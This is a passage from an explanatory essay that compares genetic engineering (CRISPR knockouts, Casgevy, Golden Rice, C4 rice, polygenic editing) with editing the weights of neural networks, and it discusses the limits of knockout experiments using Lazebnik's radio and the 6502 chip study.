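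If all lengths of change were equally likely, two thirds of faulty repairs would garble the gene. Humans and mice have two copies of most genes, and faulty repairs would garble both in four cases out of nine, which is a high success rate given that the editor doesn't choose any of the bases. Real repairs are less random, because the neighbouring sequence influences which bases disappear. Soon after the first CRISPR experiments in mammalian cells, researchers knocked out two mouse genes in one step, according to *The rapidly advancing Class 2 CRISPR‐Cas technologies*.

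Faulty repair can occasionally fix a gene too. *CRISPR Taking the Front Seat in Immunotherapy* notes that researchers have used it to restore genes whose triplets were already shifted, since a second shift can cancel the first.

### Inserting a chosen sequence

To insert a sequence, the editor also supplies a piece of DNA with the new sequence in the middle and ends that match the DNA on either side of the cut. The cell can use this piece as a template for the repair, but only around the time it copies its DNA, and the process can take hours. Error-prone repair can happen at any time and usually closes the cut first.

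Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Chromatin Modifications Orchestrate DNA Repair Pathway Choice*, put the typical success rate of template repair at 0.5 to 20 percent. Error-prone repair often exceeds 20 to 70 percent. *Targeted integration in human cells through single crossover* gives a far lower rate for inserting whole cassettes of DNA by the usual method, between one in a million and one in 100,000. These estimates differ so widely that any figure for how hard insertion is should come with the method and the kind of insert.

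Traits that need several insertions are harder still. If a trait needs five insertions and each works 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will succeed in one cell in 100,000. For five independent knockouts that each work half the time, the rate is one cell in 32.

Researchers can raise the rate by blocking error-prone repair, but this can also damage the genome. Chen and colleagues report that AZD7648, a drug that blocks this repair, causes deletions thousands to millions of bases long and the loss of whole chromosome arms, which the usual tests of an edit can easily miss. Fact editing has a similar problem, since some models edited with AlphaEdit passed the standard tests but still wrote incoherent text.

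The success rates in genetic engineering have no counterpart in a neural network, where writing 131,072 chosen numbers is no harder than writing 131,072 zeros. The only difficulty for a network editor is knowing which numbers to write, which these rates don't measure.

### Casgevy and the woolly mouse

Casgevy, a treatment for two inherited blood diseases, uses a knockout to restore the production of fetal haemoglobin. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In sickle cell disease, a mutation affecting the adult form makes red blood cells stiff and curved. The fetal form, which people make before birth, doesn't have this fault, but a protein called BCL11A largely shuts down its production after birth.

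Casgevy treats sickle cell disease without correcting the mutation that causes it. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, and a laboratory uses CRISPR to cut a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A in developing red blood cells. Imperfect repair of the cut disrupts that stretch, so the cells make less BCL11A and start making fetal haemoglobin again. Doctors use chemotherapy to clear the patient's old marrow before returning the edited cells.

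Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023. In the trial that supported the American approval, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

Astra's repair of Qwen's reasoning loops closely resembles Casgevy, since both edits counteract something that was holding back an existing ability. Casgevy is more selective, though. It disrupts a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A mainly in the cells that become red blood cells. BCL11A also matters in the brain and the immune system, so disabling the whole gene everywhere could do serious harm. Astra's edit also acted on answers that would have finished without it.

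Knocking out a gene can look like engineering a complex trait. In March 2025, Colossal Biosciences presented mice with long, wavy, golden hair as a step towards recreating the woolly mammoth. It had modified seven genes at once, but one of the main changes disabled Fgf5, whose protein normally signals hair to stop growing. Mice without that protein grow much longer hair. Colossal chose most of the genes because researchers already knew that changing them altered the coats of mice.

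Colossal's woolly mice are good evidence that scientists can make several genetic changes together and get the coat they predicted. A mammoth's adaptation to cold also involves fat, blood and metabolism, so the mice are only weak evidence that anyone can rebuild it. Colossal presented the mice before testing whether they tolerated cold better than ordinary mice.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice received new genes, but only for the missing steps of a pathway. The white part of a rice grain contains no beta carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A. It does contain a starting material, GGPP, and it can make the enzyme for the last step, according to *A novel approach to carotenoid accumulation in rice callus*. The developers had to supply the two steps in between:

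```
GGPP  ──PSY──>  phytoene  ──CRTI──>  lycopene  ──LCYb──>  beta carotene
       (added)             (added)              (rice's own)
```

The choice of genes made a large difference. *Carotenoids in Cereal Food Crops* recounts that the first version used a daffodil gene for PSY and a bacterial gene for CRTI. Its developers also tried adding a daffodil gene for the last step, which the rice could already carry out. *Genes and Their Molecular Functions Determining Seed Structure, Components, and Quality* reports that Golden Rice 2 replaced the daffodil PSY gene with one from maize, and that its grains contained 23 times as much beta carotene. The developers also attached a switch that turns the new genes on only in the grain.

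The edit that taught a small network the verb "jump" is a close match, because it too supplied only the missing links.

Inserting DNA can also cause a kind of side effect that editing weights doesn't. The method behind Golden Rice doesn't control where in the genome the new DNA lands, so developers make many plants and select the good ones. In one line that breeders in India used, the new DNA had landed in a gene for transporting a growth hormone, and the plants grew poorly. The line that reached farmers in the Philippines came from a different insertion.

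Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* that farmers planted 38 hectares of the rice in the 2022 wet season and 117 hectares in the 2023 one. The harvested rice contained enough beta carotene to meet at least 30 percent of a young child's estimated average requirement for vitamin A.

The added function works in Golden Rice, and the obstacle to growing the plant has been legal. Environmental groups and farmers had been challenging the rice since 2017, as *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* recounts. In April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals ordered an end to commercial propagation, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects. PhilRice, the government institute that develops the rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines'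 genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December that the order was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), published in June, mentioned Supreme Court rulings in the case without giving their outcome.

### C4 rice

The hardest of these cases is an attempt to change how rice captures carbon dioxide. The enzyme that does this in most plants also captures oxygen, which wastes energy. Maize and some other plants largely avoid this waste with an extra cycle called C4 photosynthesis. Their outer leaf cells bind carbon dioxide into a four-carbon acid. The acid moves to inner cells around the leaf's veins and releases the carbon dioxide there, in concentrations high enough that the enzyme captures little oxygen.

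An international project has been trying to install this cycle in rice since the late 2000s, in the hope of raising yields by up to half. Besides adding the enzymes, researchers have to make each one work in the right type of cell and give the acids a route between the cells. Unlike Golden Rice, this rice also needs new anatomy, with more chloroplasts (the structures where photosynthesis happens) in the inner cells and veins that lie closer together.

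Ermakova and colleagues (2021), in *Installation of C4 photosynthetic pathway enzymes in rice using a single construct*, gave rice the maize genes for five enzymes of the C4 cycle, all of which were active. Carbon flow through the first binding step rose tenfold but was still only about 2 percent of that in maize, and little of the resulting acid completed the cycle. Other researchers had used maize genes to increase the number of chloroplasts in the inner cells (*Re-creation of a Key Step in the Evolutionary Switch from C3 to C4 Leaf Anatomy*, 2017). By 2025, nobody had combined the parts into a rice plant with a working C4 cycle.

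Engineering C4 photosynthesis into ordinary plants may still be possible. It has evolved independently more than 60 times, so these plants probably already have many of the necessary parts. But C4 evolved over millions of years, through stages that were each useful or harmless enough to survive. Engineers have to keep building on an incomplete cycle until it starts to benefit the plant.

Li and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they added a ninth operation to a string-editing network. The new operation worked alone but mostly failed when combined with the old ones.

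### One gene, many traits

Two features of genetics make complex traits hard to edit. Many genes affect more than one trait (pleiotropy), and many traits depend on a large number of genes (polygenic traits). Height, for example, is polygenic. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites about 12,000 places in the genome that are statistically linked to height, and a common variant at one of them typically changes height by a millimetre or less.

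Superposition gives trained networks close parallels to both, so deleting a neuron may damage unrelated abilities and still leave the target partly in place.

Visscher and colleagues calculated what might happen if someone could edit embryos at ten well-chosen places for each disease. The table shows the lifetime risk:

| Disease | Without editing (%) | After ten edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5 | under 0.6 |
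| Schizophrenia | 1 | 0.1 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10 | 0.2 |
| Major depression | 15 | 9 |

These drops are so large partly because of the way genetic and other influences combine to cause disease. In the standard model, many small influences sum to a liability that follows a bell curve, and people above some threshold become ill. For a disease that affects 10 percent of people, the threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If editing lowers an average person's expected liability by 1.6 standard deviations, the threshold is then 2.88 standard deviations above it, and only 0.2 percent of people with that expected liability become ill. Ten edits can shift diabetes liability this much because some strongly protective variants are rare, so nearly everyone could benefit from adding them.

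The calculation assumes that the chosen variants cause the disease, but geneticists don't yet know whether most of them do. If the two strongest of ten variants for coronary artery disease turned out to have no effect, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Editing at this scale isn't feasible now, though Visscher and colleagues think that changing tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo might become possible in about 30 years.

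Pleiotropy may be the bigger problem. Some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and nobody can reliably predict what an untried combination of variants would do to a developing embryo. For this reason, Visscher and colleagues expect the real benefits to be smaller than their model predicts.

One reason for optimism is that most genetic variation in humans seems to be additive, meaning that the effect of one variant depends little on the others, at least within the existing range of variation. Experiments with task vectors found that small weight changes also roughly add up, but large ones interact. In both fields, it is safer to predict the effect of several small changes than of one large one.

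### Broken radios and damaged chips

Successfully knocking out a part doesn't show that anyone understands it. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this argument in 2002. His essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* imagines biologists studying a radio with their normal methods. They would buy many identical radios and remove parts one at a time. Someone would find that the music stops when a certain wire is removed, and would give that wire an important name before learning that it only connects the radio to its antenna.

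Such a catalogue might help if a part had burned out, because the biologists could replace it. It wouldn't help with a radio whose adjustable parts are undamaged but set to the wrong values. An engineer could fix that radio with a circuit diagram and some measurements. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similarly exact, quantitative language. His warning about relying on a catalogue of parts applies well to neural networks, because they consist almost entirely of adjustable parts.

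In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the experiment. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Then they disabled each transistor in turn. This had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In the remaining 385 cases, it stopped some games but not others.

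The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistor", though a researcher could easily conclude that it does after finding a transistor whose loss stopped only that game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it depends on the missing one. A neuron whose ablation ruins one task may likewise not be specific to that task.

Jonas and Kording also had the complete wiring of the chip and could record every transistor at every moment. The standard analyses they borrowed from neuroscience still didn't recover how the chip is organized, which its designers already knew. Complete access to a network's weights may not solve the problem either. Jonas and Kording recommended testing such methods first on machines whose workings are known, and interpretability researchers use hand-compiled networks for the same purpose.

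### Breeding, engineering and statistics

Franzen put gene editing in the headline of an article about Astra's repair of Qwen, while Takehi preferred to compare weights to "readable, editable code". The comparison with code is also imperfect, because a single weight rarely has a clear meaning the way a named function in a program does.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside networks, likens ordinary training to selective breeding and its own planned training method to genetic engineering. Breeders who select for one trait often get others along with it, and so do people who train networks. In Goodfire's example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to work out which features each training step would strengthen and, in this case,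 keep only the improvement in mathematics.

Simply removing the pirate-slang direction from the gradient fails because the network then learns to produce the slang another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that work with the gradient, and it explicitly rejects writing networks by hand. Its current techniques handle fairly simple behaviours and small circuits, so for now genetic engineering describes the company's goal.

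In *Black Box Biology*, GeneSmith (2023) argues that useful genetic edits depend more on good statistics than on understanding mechanisms. GeneSmith says the traditional approach, which relies on understanding mechanisms, restricts medicine to rare diseases with one well-understood cause. Most common diseases involve thousands of genes. A study of 180,000 people with diabetes can find 237 places in the genome that affect the risk, and GeneSmith argues that a reasonable expectation of benefit is enough to justify changing them. The post compares the traditional approach to building a neural network by tuning its weights by hand, which GeneSmith evidently considered absurd.

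By 2026, Astra and Claude Opus were doing something close to that, sometimes with good results. But the comparison still somewhat favours GeneSmith. Gradient training doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, and it can add functions that nobody has managed to add by hand.

One reader of the post objected that a variant's statistical link to a trait doesn't prove that changing the variant will have any effect, because the variant may just be common among people who eat badly. GeneSmith replied that comparing siblings can expose such coincidences. Another reader pointed out that changing all 237 places would create a genome far outside the range of the data, where the statistics may no longer hold. GeneSmith's claim that side effects would be minor applied only within roughly the normal human range.

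The history of Casgevy supports a position in between, although GeneSmith presents it as a product of the traditional approach. Statistical studies of whole genomes first linked the gene BCL11A to differences in people's fetal haemoglobin. Laboratory work then established that the gene's protein suppresses fetal haemoglobin and located the stretch of DNA to cut. Without that laboratory work, the developers would have had a promising region but no safe way to use it.

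### Where networks are different

Many of the practical obstacles in genetics don't exist for networks. CRISPR can cut DNA at the wrong place, and Visscher and colleagues estimate that such errors could substantially reduce the health or fertility of people with heavily edited genomes. A program that edits a network changes only the weights the editor chose, so all side effects come from those intended changes. Subtracting the numbers it added restores the original network, provided that the program has kept them exactly.

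Edits to a neural network are also far quicker to test. Gan and Isola could try thousands of altered copies of one model and discard the failures, while the Golden Rice pilot needed a growing season for each harvest. A researcher can also run the original and edited networks on the same inputs, so any difference in their outputs comes from the edit (apart from randomness in the sampling), whereas modified and unmodified plants in a field also differ in soil, weather and pests.

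The largest advantage of working with a neural network is the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each weight would affect performance. The biological equivalent would be a single measurement showing how a slight change to each part of the rice genome would affect the C4 cycle. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, which is why large ones have so little chance of helping in Fisher's model, and breeders can only choose among the variants that turn up. Comparing training with selective breeding therefore makes training sound less directed than it is.

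In other ways, genetics is easier. Nearly all living things use the same code to turn triplets into proteins, so a gene from maize or a soil bacterium can work in rice. Zagado and colleagues report that breeders crossed the Golden Rice trait into other popular varieties, producing 23 new lines. Weight edits don't transfer this way between separately trained networks, so Li and colleagues had to rerun their programs on each one.

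A gene also has a recognizable beginning and end, and geneticists can attach a switch that limits its activity to one tissue. An ordinary trained network has no such boundaries between its functions. Li and colleagues had to build their own switch, the gate for noisy pictures, and a later program overwrote it.
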